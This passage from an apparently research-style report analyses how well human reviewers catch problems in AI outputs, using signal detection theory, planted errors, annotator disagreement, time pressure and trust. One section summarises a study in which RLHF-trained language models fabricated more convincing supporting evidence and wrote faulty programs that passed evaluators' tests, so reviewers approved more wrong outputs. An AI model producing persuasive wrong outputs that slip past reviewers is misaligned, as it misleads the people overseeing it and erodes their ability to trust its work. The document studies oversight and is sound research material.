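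Most studies collect more decisions by having many reviewers judge the same cases, but those decisions are not independent. If one planted error happens to be obvious, every reviewer will catch it. Dong and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole videos instead of single ratings.

### What confidence ratings add

The formulas for d′ and c can mislead if problems give more varied impressions than sound outputs, as signals usually do in detection experiments. Suppose impressions of problems vary one and a half times as much as those of sound outputs, and the centres of the two curves are 2 units apart. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.5 has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, which gives a d′ of 1.5. If the same reviewer's threshold rises to 2, the rates fall to 50% and 2%, which gives a d′ of 2.0. Sensitivity seems to have improved,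 although only the threshold has moved. In a study of hurry, this artefact could hide a real loss of detection if the threshold also rose. It may also explain part of the rise in d′ when Anthropic added a stricter second stage to its automated checker.

Confidence ratings can show whether the spreads are unequal. An analyst can divide a five-point scale, from "certainly sound" to "certainly a problem", into passes and flags at four places. Each cutoff gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so a single test yields four points on the ROC curve. If the distributions for sound outputs and problems are both bell-shaped, the z-values of these points fall on a straight line whose slope is the spread of sound outputs divided by the spread of problems. The slope is 1 when the spreads are equal and 0.67 in the example above.

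The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen problem gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen sound output, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a reviewer who guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and it doesn't depend on where the reviewer puts the threshold. *Represented but misread* converts the area into sensitivity with d′ = √2 × z(area). The experts in *EduPanel* had an area of 0.77, which gives a d′ of about 1.0, close to the 1.1 calculated from their rates of objection.

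Confidence ratings can also help explain why a reviewer missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced silent defects. Participants who missed defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and others misread the evidence they had. A reviewer with a high threshold for flagging problems would be more likely to pass such an output with some unease, so confident misses suggest that the reviewer never noticed evidence of a problem.

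Researchers need to decide in advance how to score "not sure" answers. *Socially fluent AI* left them out of its calculation of d′. In a study of time pressure, leaving them out could remove the hardest cases from one condition and make detection there look better than it was. An ROC curve based on ratings can include them as the middle of the scale.

### Mixed thresholds and unread outputs

Pooling reviewers' decisions before calculating d′ can make sensitivity appear to fall when no reviewer's sensitivity has changed. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 1.80, but one has a threshold of −1 and the other +1. Their average hit rate is 72% and their average false-alarm rate is 28%, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.14. If a deadline makes some reviewers object to everything doubtful and others let it all through, the pooled data will show weaker detection even if everyone detects as well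 as before. The same can happen with a single reviewer whose threshold drifts during a work shift.

Inattention distorts d′ and c in a different way. If a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a threshold at the midpoint starts passing 30% of outputs without reading them, the hit rate falls from 84% to 59% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 11%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.45 and a c of 0.50, as if the reviewer had become both worse at telling good outputs from bad and more reluctant to flag them, even though neither has changed for the outputs they read.

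Planting some blatant problems in the queue helps to show when a reviewer is skipping items. A reviewer with a raised threshold will still flag nearly all of them, but one who leaves 30% of the queue unread will miss about 30% of them. Reading times and records of which files the reviewer opened can help too. Removing inattentive reviewers before the analysis is riskier, because if time pressure makes people stop reading, removing them hides part of its effect.

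A hierarchical Bayesian model handles much of this in one analysis. It gives each reviewer their own d′ and c and assumes these values come from a wider population of reviewers. The fewer cases a reviewer has, the more their estimates move towards the group average. The model can also allow some planted problems to be harder than others and include each reviewer's probability of answering without reading. It produces a range of plausible values for the deadline's effect on d′ and another for its effect on c. It can't make up for missing false-alarm data, though, and with few cases its results depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

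### What planted problems distort

Seeding raises the base rate of problems. In *EduPanel*, 26 of the 120 scores, or 22%, were valid planted errors. Among the 86 scores that the researchers hadn't altered, only 6, or 7%, were more than a point away from the researchers' own answer. Reviewers who notice that problems are common should lower their threshold, so a test like this can make them look more willing to object than they are in ordinary work. Even if seeding only raises the share of problems from 1% to 2%, the best threshold for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 falls by about 0.35. Planting fewer problems reduces the distortion, but at one per hundred outputs, collecting 40 planted problems takes 4,000 outputs.

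Planted problems may also be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Dong and colleagues dropped errors if the experts had no clear consensus or if checking them required knowledge from outside the video. This made it clearer that the remaining errors were real, but it removed cases that might well fool a reviewer. The experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, so the overall rate of 44% depended partly on the sizes the researchers chose.

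Measured detection also depends on the kinds of error planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Every system would have looked better if the set had contained no omissions. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the results can't show whether the best system was more sensitive or just flagged more often. It's also unknown how the mix of planted errors compares with the mix in real papers.

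Reviewers may also recognise planted errors as plants. *Measuring the Human Contribution* reports that when an AI was told to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the plant. The test now uses code to insert errors after the AI has replied, but a clumsy insertion could still stand out. Suppose a reviewer would catch 50% of natural problems, but recognises 30% of the plants, flags all of those, and catches half of the others. The measured hit rate is then 65%, and with a false-alarm rate of 10%, d′ appears to be 1.67 instead of 1.28. If people recognise plants more easily when they have time, the test will also exaggerate the harm done by hurry.

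The alternative is to audit real work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a blind audit of finished work, some done with the AI tool and some without, that counts the defects people let through. An audit of a review queue measures natural problems, but it needs a very large sample when they are rare. Suppose reviewers flag 900 of 10,000 outputs, and auditors confirm that 70 of the flags are right. The auditors then check 1,000 of the 9,100 passed outputs and find 3 problems. Scaled up, that is about 27 missed problems and a hit rate of 72%. But because the auditors found only 3 problems, the hit rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 93%. Planted problems give a more precise estimate of how reviewers handle planted problems, and a smaller audit can then show whether reviewers miss natural problems in ways that the planted ones didn't predict.

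### When people disagree about what is harmful

All these calculations assume that someone knows the right answer, but people disagree about harm much as they do about fairness. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people label the same 1,050 AI responses according to whether they complied with a malicious request. The two agreed on 92.6% of the responses, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, so both must have marked the same 93, the first alone another 68, and the second alone another 10.

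If the first annotator is right, the second has a hit rate of 58%, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a threshold of about 1.0. If the second is right, the first has a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 7% and a threshold of about 0.1. These labels alone cannot show whether the 68 responses were problems the second annotator missed or false alarms by the first.

Annotators agree less when harm is more a matter of interpretation. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.66 for the two annotators above. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports 0.55 for prompts chosen because a strong automated filter had misclassified them. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, kappa for whether a response was harmful averaged 0.31, and annotators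 disputed 27% of 525 responses. Kappa was especially low for responses that expressed pity.

Some of this disagreement looks like a difference in threshold. The *DisaBench* annotators' ratings of prompts put the categories of harm in almost the same order, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Settling the disputes also raised the apparent base rate of harm, from 17.5% of the responses on which annotators agreed to 23.6% of the whole set after a fifth person decided the disputed ones.

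Reviewers may also disagree because they misread the task, find the policy unclear or hold different values, none of which concerns how much evidence they want. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 conversations with an AI, each rated by 123 people. They fitted simple rules to each person's ratings and compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' ratings. Some people had misread the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user was abusive, even when the AI had replied safely. Others objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing, a case that the written policy left unclear. Demographic groups also differed in what they regarded as unsafe. Against the experts' labels, all of these count as false alarms. Misreading calls for better instructions, and an unclear policy needs clarifying,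 but a difference in values requires a decision about whose standard applies. A majority vote would hide that difference. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studies such disagreement directly, using 150 prompts rated by 100 people.

The AI under review can also influence the scores that reviewers are judged against. In *EduPanel*, a researcher set the correct scores after reading the experts' blind ratings and the AI's commentary. The AI's scores differed from these correct scores by an average of 0.55 points, but from a consensus of the experts' blind ratings by 0.85 points. An expert who disagreed with the AI could therefore be counted as raising a false alarm partly because the AI's commentary had influenced the correct score.

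A study of time pressure can partly avoid this problem by measuring each reviewer's hurried judgments against those the same reviewer makes without a deadline. This shows what the deadline changed without deciding whose view of harm is right. However, it assumes that a reviewer's standard stays the same, and Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who check an AI agent's work have subjective and changing criteria for what is correct. For a general estimate of sensitivity, it is safer to use cases on which careful judges agree and to report flags on disputed cases separately, although this makes the test easier.

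### When the outputs change instead of the reviewer

The hit rate may also fall because the outputs have changed, even if the reviewer has not. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards outputs people rate highly, usually by using an automated estimate of their ratings. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset, along with its argument for that answer. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program written for a problem from the APPS benchmark and could run their own tests. None of the participants knew which version they were judging.

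| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases are 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. This report counts these approvals as missed problems, though the paper calls them false positives. They come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

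The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes for both versions on QuALITY, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong outputs had become more convincing. The trained model invented better supporting evidence for wrong answers, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the picture of two curves, the curve for outputs with problems had moved towards the curve for sound outputs.

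The paper doesn't report d′, but its overall error rates suggest that sensitivity fell. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 42.9% of QuALITY answers before RLHF and 58.5% after it. Each question had two options, and training barely changed the model's accuracy. If about half of the answers were right, a reviewer with any positive d′ would be correct more than half the time wherever they put the threshold, so a shift in threshold alone couldn't produce an error rate of 58.5%.

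Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training. On QuALITY, the program that gave the rewards wasn't given the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The model being trained was given passages cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When the critics reran training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other QuALITY setting. On APPS, where they found less severe truncation, they would be "somewhat surprised" if the faults explained most of the effect. In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team says that leaving out the passage simulates people who have no time to check a long text, and that truncation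 is common in popular training software.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It has less bearing on how the evaluators judged the outputs, and the critics didn't repeat that part of the study. People with the same time limit missed far more of the trained models' errors, whatever made those models persuasive. If reviewers' hit rate falls after an update to the AI, an organisation should therefore test them again on a fixed set of old outputs before concluding that they have become careless.

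## What does time pressure do to a reviewer's decisions?

A deadline can lower the hit rate even when the outputs stay the same. Hurried reviewers may decide on less evidence, stop looking before they reach the problem, or run out of time, in which case the outcome is set by a rule. These three responses affect false alarms differently.

### Deciding on less evidence

Signal detection theory starts from a finished impression of an output. Evidence-accumulation models describe how that impression builds up. In the best known, the diffusion model, a reviewer keeps a running total of the evidence. Signs of a problem push the total up, signs that the output is sound push it down, and random noise moves it both ways. The reviewer flags the output if the total reaches an upper boundary and passes it if the total reaches a lower one. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies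 the effects of time pressure and delay*, write each step as

new total = old total + v + noise,

where v, the drift, is the average strength of the evidence per step. Papers on these models often call the boundaries "thresholds", but they are not the threshold c. The gap between the boundaries determines how much evidence the reviewer gathers before deciding either way, while c describes which decision the reviewer leans towards.

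Time pressure brings the boundaries closer together. The reviewer decides sooner, but noise is more likely to carry the total to the wrong boundary, so misses and false flags both become more common. The result changes if the total starts nearer one boundary, for example because the reviewer expects most outputs to be sound. The evidence usually outweighs this head start when the boundaries are far apart, but the same head start covers much more of the distance when they are close.

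If the boundaries are a distance A above and below the midpoint, the total starts at s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, then

P(flag) = [1 − e^(−2v(A + s))] / [1 − e^(−4vA)].

Suppose v is +1 for problems and −1 for sound outputs, and time pressure lowers A from 1 to 0.5. The next table compares a reviewer who starts at the midpoint with reviewers who start 0.25 closer to passing or to flagging.

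| Starting point | Pace | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Unhurried | 88% | 12% | 2.36 | 0 |
| Midpoint | Hurried | 73% | 27% | 1.23 | 0 |
| Towards passing | Unhurried | 79% | 6% | 2.33 | 0.35 |
| Towards passing | Hurried | 46% | 10% | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| Towards flagging | Unhurried | 94% | 21% | 2.33 | −0.35 |
| Towards flagging | Hurried | 90% | 54% | 1.16 | −0.69 |

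When hurried, the reviewer who starts at the midpoint decides about 70% sooner and makes more than twice as many errors of each kind. Most of the extra errors are missed problems for the reviewer who starts closer to passing, and false alarms for the one who starts closer to flagging. In both cases c moves further from zero, even though the reviewer's starting point hasn't changed.

Chen and Krajbich tested this idea on decisions about money. In 200 choices, 102 people divided sums between themselves and an anonymous partner, sometimes with only two seconds to decide. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. If the time limit had only moved the decision boundaries closer together, both groups would have chosen more randomly. The experiment shows that the same deadline can shift people's decisions in opposite directions, though sharing money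 is very different from detecting errors.

Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, studied a task closer to review. Students and pathologists judged whether images of single white blood cells showed blast cells, which are associated with acute leukaemia. In some blocks they had five seconds and were told to be accurate, and in others they had one second and were told to be quick. Under time pressure, sensitivity fell from 1.45 to 1.22 among students, from 2.22 to 1.86 among less experienced pathologists and from 2.73 to 2.50 among more experienced ones, but only the students' fall was statistically reliable. The threshold didn't reliably change in any group. A diffusion model fitted to the answers and response times suggested that students and pathologists had moved their boundaries closer together, with no starting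 bias.

In separate blocks, a red dot sometimes warned that the next cell was probably a blast, and was right 65% of the time. The warning moved the starting point slightly towards "blast". Because the researchers never combined the warning with the speed instruction, the experiment doesn't show whether time pressure increases this bias.

Hurry may also make the evidence itself worse. In a task about the direction of moving dots, *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* found that emphasising speed made people decide on less evidence throughout training, but reduced the quality of that evidence only at the beginning. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* found that people were less accurate under tighter deadlines even when their decisions took equally long. Simulations reproduced this by lowering the amount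 of evidence needed for a decision, without assuming any loss in its quality. If the training result holds for review, hurrying will harm newcomers' decisions more than those of experienced reviewers.

Some rise in c under a deadline is also sensible, because the best threshold depends on sensitivity. In the running example, where 1% of outputs are problems and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c rises from 0.34 to 0.68 when d′ falls from 2 to 1.

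### When "found nothing" becomes "nothing there"

Reviewers also have to search a long output for faults. They can flag a 400-line code change as soon as they find a serious one, but no single line shows that the change is sound, so they have to decide when they have looked enough.

Mazor (2025) argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* that concluding something is absent depends on believing you would have noticed it. In his example, a shopper who can't smell any durian, a pungent fruit, sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. If they can smell the mandarin, the lack of a durian smell is stronger evidence that the shop has no durian. A hurried reviewer may still believe they would have noticed a problem when they have read too little to justify that belief.

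Suppose 1% of outputs contain a problem, and a reviewer who reads each output in full notices 90% of the problems. When this reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the output contains a problem is 0.1%. If the reviewer reads only half of each output, and so notices 45% of the problems, the chance is 0.55%, more than five times as high, even though the reviewer can truthfully report having looked and found nothing in both cases.

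Early stopping affects false alarms differently from deciding on less evidence. In a hypothetical example, an output has ten parts, at most one of which is faulty. The reviewer objects to 80% of faulty parts and 2% of sound ones, and flags the output if they object to any part. Reading all ten parts gives a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. Reading five at random lowers these rates to 46% and 10%. As a result, d′ falls from 1.87 to 1.19 and c rises from about zero to 0.71, although the reviewer judges each part exactly as before. False alarms fall because the reviewer reads fewer sound parts that they could wrongly object to.

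People searching for a problem can learn to stop too soon, because they usually know how long it took to find the last one but not how many they have missed. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) had 38 students search 24 small broken rings for one with its gap at the top. The researchers used an eye tracker to secretly make a target appear near where the student was looking, after two seconds in one block and four in the other. When there was no target, students gave up about 0.65 seconds sooner in the two-second block. They received no feedback on misses in either block. A reviewer who mostly catches obvious errors could likewise learn to expect problems to appear quickly, and stop before finding a subtle one.

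Reviewers who find one problem may also stop looking for others. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, asked lay people and radiologists to find faint faces in forest scenes, allowing an average of 30 seconds per scene. Both groups missed more of the hard-to-see faces when the scene also contained an easy one. The effect was largest among those who stopped soonest after finding the easy face. Earlier studies had given mixed evidence on whether stopping early causes such misses, and the time budget may be one reason the link appeared here. A missed second problem does no immediate harm if the reviewer blocks the whole output, but it matters more if the reviewer corrects the obvious mistake and passes the rest.

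Even so, looking in the right place isn't enough. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites eye-tracking evidence that radiologists never looked near more than a third of the cancers they missed. That leaves many that they looked near but failed to recognise or report.

### What happens when the clock runs out

If a reviewer hasn't answered by the deadline, the system has to either let the output through or hold it back, and this choice affects the measured threshold.

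Suppose a deadline expires on 40% of outputs in the running example, whether or not they are problems, and the reviewer judges the other 60% as accurately as before. The table counts held outputs as flagged and gives the loss for 10,000 outputs in units of false alarms.

| Timed-out outputs | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Apparent d′ | Apparent c | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.34 | 2,170 |
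| 40%, all passed | 45% | 5% | 1.5 | 0.87 | 3,300 |
| 40%, all held | 85% | 45% | 1.1 | −0.45 | 5,260 |

The same haste makes the reviewer look reluctant to object under one rule and eager under the other. Sensitivity appears to drop under both rules, because the time limit applies whether or not an output has a problem.

Holding unjudged outputs by default does more harm here than passing all 10,000 outputs unread, which would do 5,000 units of harm, even though holding seems more cautious. An unjudged output has a 1% chance of being a problem, so passing it does less expected harm than holding it unless a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If holding only sends the output to another reviewer, and that reviewer catches the problems, then holding does less harm than passing when a delay is less than about half as bad as a false alarm.

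Timeouts are unlikely to be random. Reviewers can stop when they find a problem but must keep looking when they don't, so they may run out of time more often on sound outputs. If time runs out on 45% of sound outputs but only 20% of flawed ones, passing the timed-out outputs by default gives an apparent d′ of 1.9 and a c of 0.70, while holding them gives a d′ of 0.8 and a c of −0.41. The default alone can therefore determine whether a study finds that time pressure barely affected detection or more than halved it.

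### Luggage screening with five seconds per bag

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) randomly assigned 48 novices to a time limit of 5 or 10 seconds for examining each X-ray image of a bag, and analysed the results of 45. Each person saw 240 images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Participants saw the whole bag for 0.2 seconds, then used a mouse to move a small window over the greyed-out image, which let the researchers record how much of it each person uncovered. The hit and false-alarm rates below were calculated from the paper's averages and group sizes.

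| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Hit rate | 94% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 14% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.244 | −0.048 |

With less time, misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. The paper measures sensitivity with d_a, a version of d′ that allows for distributions of unequal width. It concludes that hurried participants became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones and needed more evidence before reporting a threat.

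The first conclusion is much firmer than the second. If the threshold stays fixed relative to harmless bags, a fall of 0.85 in sensitivity raises c by about 0.42. c rose by only 0.20, so hurried participants had a lower threshold relative to harmless bags, which is why they raised more false alarms. But if they had weighed misses against false alarms as the unhurried group did, the cost-minimising rule would have put c at about −0.35, so by that standard they reported threats too rarely.

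The threshold is even harder to interpret because the experiment recorded "no threat" when participants didn't answer in time, and they knew this. One person in the five-second group never pressed the "no threat" key for a harmless bag and instead let the time run out. Some of the extra misses may have been timeouts rather than judgments that the bag was safe. If the default had been to send unanswered bags to a manual search, those slow decisions would have counted as hits and false alarms, and c might have moved the other way. No published experiment seems to have compared these two defaults under the same deadline.

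People deciding on less evidence is a better explanation for the extra false alarms than the default or early stopping alone. A timeout could never produce a false alarm, so the default can't have caused them, and early stopping should reduce them.

Participants also showed signs of stopping early. They uncovered about 15% of the image per second with the five-second limit, compared with 11% with the ten-second limit, but they had still seen less of the harmless bags when they ended their search. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quadrant of the image. Participants with five seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quadrant, whereas location made no difference to detection with ten seconds. A hurried reviewer of AI outputs may similarly check the places where errors usually occur and miss errors elsewhere.

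An automated aid advised participants in half of the trials, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign that it changed the effects of time pressure. The small window prevented participants from using peripheral vision, which professional screeners can use. Real bags also contain weapons far less often than the bags in the experiment did.

### Face matching without a cut-off

Haste can cause misses even without a timeout rule. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, asked students to decide, as passport officers do, whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen until the student answered. A gauge showed whether they were keeping to an average time per pair, so they could spend longer on a hard pair and make up the time later. A miss here means answering "same person" when the photographs show two different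 people. Only about 8% of pairs were mismatched in this way, and students knew that such pairs would be less common.

In the first experiment, 80 students worked to average times of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds. Their sensitivity was lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 10, but time pressure had no reliable effect on their threshold. In the second, 60 students had targets of 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds, and those who fell behind heard prompts such as "go faster!" The students favoured neither answer at 8 and 6 seconds, but favoured "same person" at 4 and 2. With those two shorter targets, they detected only 54% of mismatches, while their accuracy on true matches barely changed.

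Weaker detection alone could produce more misses with unchanged false alarms. So could a combination of changes in the diffusion model, where closer boundaries would increase both kinds of error but a strong enough head start towards "same person" would cancel the increase in false alarms. Students had reason to start closer to that answer because they knew mismatches were uncommon. However, Fysh and Bindemann report that an earlier study with equal numbers of matches and mismatches found a similar bias that grew under time pressure, so the rarity of mismatches can't be the whole explanation.

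The effects were also small. Error rates with a four-second target were about 7 percentage points higher than with a ten-second target in the first experiment, and about 5 points higher than with a six-second target in the second. Each student saw only three or four mismatches at each speed, so estimates of individual sensitivity are very rough. The looser targets hardly constrained anyone, as students took about three seconds per pair even when they had eight. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) used clearer photographs and found that accuracy was worst with a one-second target, which 6 of 20 people failed to meet over the whole experiment.

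### Hurried readers also reject more true statements

Reading experiments show more clearly that haste can raise false alarms. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 Americans to judge 32 news headlines, half of them false. One group had no time limit, and the other had six seconds per headline, slightly less than the median time of 6.9 seconds in a pilot without a limit.

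Under time pressure, readers believed more false headlines and rejected more true ones. If false headlines are counted as the problems to catch, sensitivity fell from 1.44 to 1.17. The threshold was −0.39 without the time limit and −0.34 with it, a difference of 0.05 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.13). Participants lost their bonus for any headline they answered late. The analysis excluded these late answers, about 2% of the total, instead of assigning them a default response that could have biased the results.

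This result doesn't fit the simplest version of the starting-bias account. Readers already leaned towards calling headlines false, so closer boundaries should have made them lean further that way. The luggage screeners also leaned towards reporting a threat, but less with five seconds than with ten. Their lean may have come from how they interpreted the evidence rather than where they started. It is therefore risky to predict the direction of a hurried reviewer's errors from their unhurried threshold alone.

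In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent news items to 110 students' phones three times a day for two weeks in 2024. Each item was the original, a paraphrase by GPT-4, or a version to which GPT-4 had added misinformation. In some trials the text disappeared after seven seconds, and students then had unlimited time to rate how likely it was to be accurate, from 1 to 5.

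With the reading limit, students rated false items 0.22 points more accurate, while their ratings of true items didn't reliably change. The limit shrank the gap between true and false items from about 1.09 points to 0.82. If a rating below some fixed point counted as a flag, this would probably mean more missed problems and little change in false alarms. But the limit both hurried students and made them answer from memory, whereas students without it could still see the text while they answered. The false items were also planted, so they may not resemble a model's accidental mistakes.

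In an experiment that Sultan and colleagues describe, people judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a task that taxed their memory, then revised their answers without the time limit or the task. Their revised answers were more accurate, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines, not because they believed more true ones. These reading experiments show that time pressure makes it harder to tell true from false, but their results differ on how much of the loss in accuracy appears as false alarms.

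### From images and headlines to code

Evidence on hurried review of AI-written code comes mostly from workplaces rather than controlled experiments. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises earlier research in which reviewers under time pressure inspected changes hastily, missed defects, approved changes with little scrutiny or left them unreviewed. These outcomes are consistent both with reviewers stopping early and with reviewers approving by default, but without false-alarm rates we can't tell how their threshold for flagging a problem changed.

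AI has increased the number of changes to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, found that AI-assisted writing added to reviewers' burden. Reviewers who used AI to help didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell as signs of AI use increased. The paper suggests that reviewers were paying less attention, which is plausible, but comments per line can also fall because changes are longer or contain fewer faults worth mentioning.

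A heavier load doesn't necessarily lead to more visible failures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output. The number of proposed changes per developer nearly doubled, while the share that developers later reversed didn't rise. Reversals are an incomplete count of misses because they include only the problems that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to a deadline. For moderation decisions, there seems to be no published experiment that varies the deadline and reports both error rates.

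The results from visual search are most useful for long outputs. A reviewer can skip the last files of a code change, much as a baggage screener can skip a corner of a bag, and both can conclude that nothing is wrong without having checked everything. Stopping early matters less for headlines, which people can read in full within six seconds.

Visual search experiments may underestimate what hurried readers miss. A screener who sees a gun can recognize it, but a wrong date in a report may look ordinary until the reader compares it with another document. A hurried reader can look at every word and still skip that comparison, and a record of where they looked would show a complete search. If the report omits information, there is no place in the text where the reader could see the error.

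Participants in most of these experiments also had only seconds, whereas a code review can take many minutes. But one medical result suggests that the loss also occurs in slower decisions. Trueblood and colleagues cite a study of laboratory staff who screened slides of cells with an automated system's help. When the time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, the share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

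## What does trust in the AI do to a reviewer's decisions?

Those laboratory staff had an automated system helping them, so the abnormalities they missed may reflect how much they trusted it as well as how little time they had. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) point out in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* that people sometimes rely on a system they report little trust in, or report trusting a system and then don't rely on it. Trust can still affect a reviewer's decisions in at least three ways.

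A reviewer who trusts the AI may underestimate how common problems are and so demand more evidence before flagging one. This lowers hits and false alarms together and leaves d′ unchanged. The reviewer may also check less, which lowers d′ because problems become harder to tell from sound outputs. Or they may treat the AI's own verdict as evidence and let it outweigh what they see, in which case their mistakes concentrate where the verdict is wrong.

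### Believing that problems are rarer than they are

The reviewer in the running example, whose d′ is 2, knows that 1% of outputs are problems and so catches about 74 of 100 problems, with about 890 false alarms. Suppose the reviewer instead wrongly believes that only 0.1% of outputs are problems. With a miss still 50 times as bad as a false alarm, β = 999/50 = 19.98 and c = (ln 19.98)/2 = 1.50. The reviewer then catches about 31 problems and raises 62 false alarms, and the total loss, measured in false alarms, rises from about 2,170 to 3,510. This may look like an improvement to the reviewer, because about one flag in three is now right, compared with one in thirteen before, and nobody sees the 43 extra misses.

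The damage could be greater in practice, because people adjust more fully for base rates than for payoffs. If reviewers made the partial adjustments that Zheng and colleagues measured in their dot task, the same false belief would cut the number of problems caught from 41 to 14.

The evidence for this effect of trust is indirect. Laboratory experiments show that people raise their threshold for reporting a signal when they expect it to be rare. But no published experiment seems to have changed only what human reviewers believe about an AI's error rate and then measured both misses and false alarms.

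### Checking less

Lijo models checking as a search. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each further minute is less likely to turn anything up, so the best time to stop depends on q, the share of drafts that are defective:

V* = κ ln(q / q†).

Here q† is the defect rate below which checking isn't worth the time. It equals κ divided by the difference between the time lost to a missed defect and the time needed to repair one. In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it adds 600 minutes later, so q† is about 0.85%.

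Suppose 10% of drafts are defective. A worker who knows this checks each draft for about 12 minutes and catches more than 90% of the defects. A worker who believes the rate is 1% checks each one for less than a minute and catches 15%. The second worker saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes about 46 minutes of later work. A manager who measures only review time will think the second worker is better.

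Lijo tested part of this model on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model, not on people. Claude reviewed 40 AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Twelve of the briefs had a wrong figure. When Lijo told Claude that 30% of briefs had a wrong figure, which was the true rate, it looked something up in every review and let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and let 9 of the 12 wrong figures through.

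The reviewer corrected a wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, and missed errors only in reviews where it never looked at such a line. Lijo had changed only the reviewer's belief about the base rate, and the harm came from less checking, not from a higher threshold for calling a figure wrong. However, a wrong figure is unmistakable beside the right one, so a higher threshold would have made little difference. The prompt also stated the cost of each lookup and of each missed error, and at a 3% error rate, checking all nine figures would have cost more than it saved. The reviewer was largely acting on those costs. People who judge vaguer problems without stated costs may behave differently.

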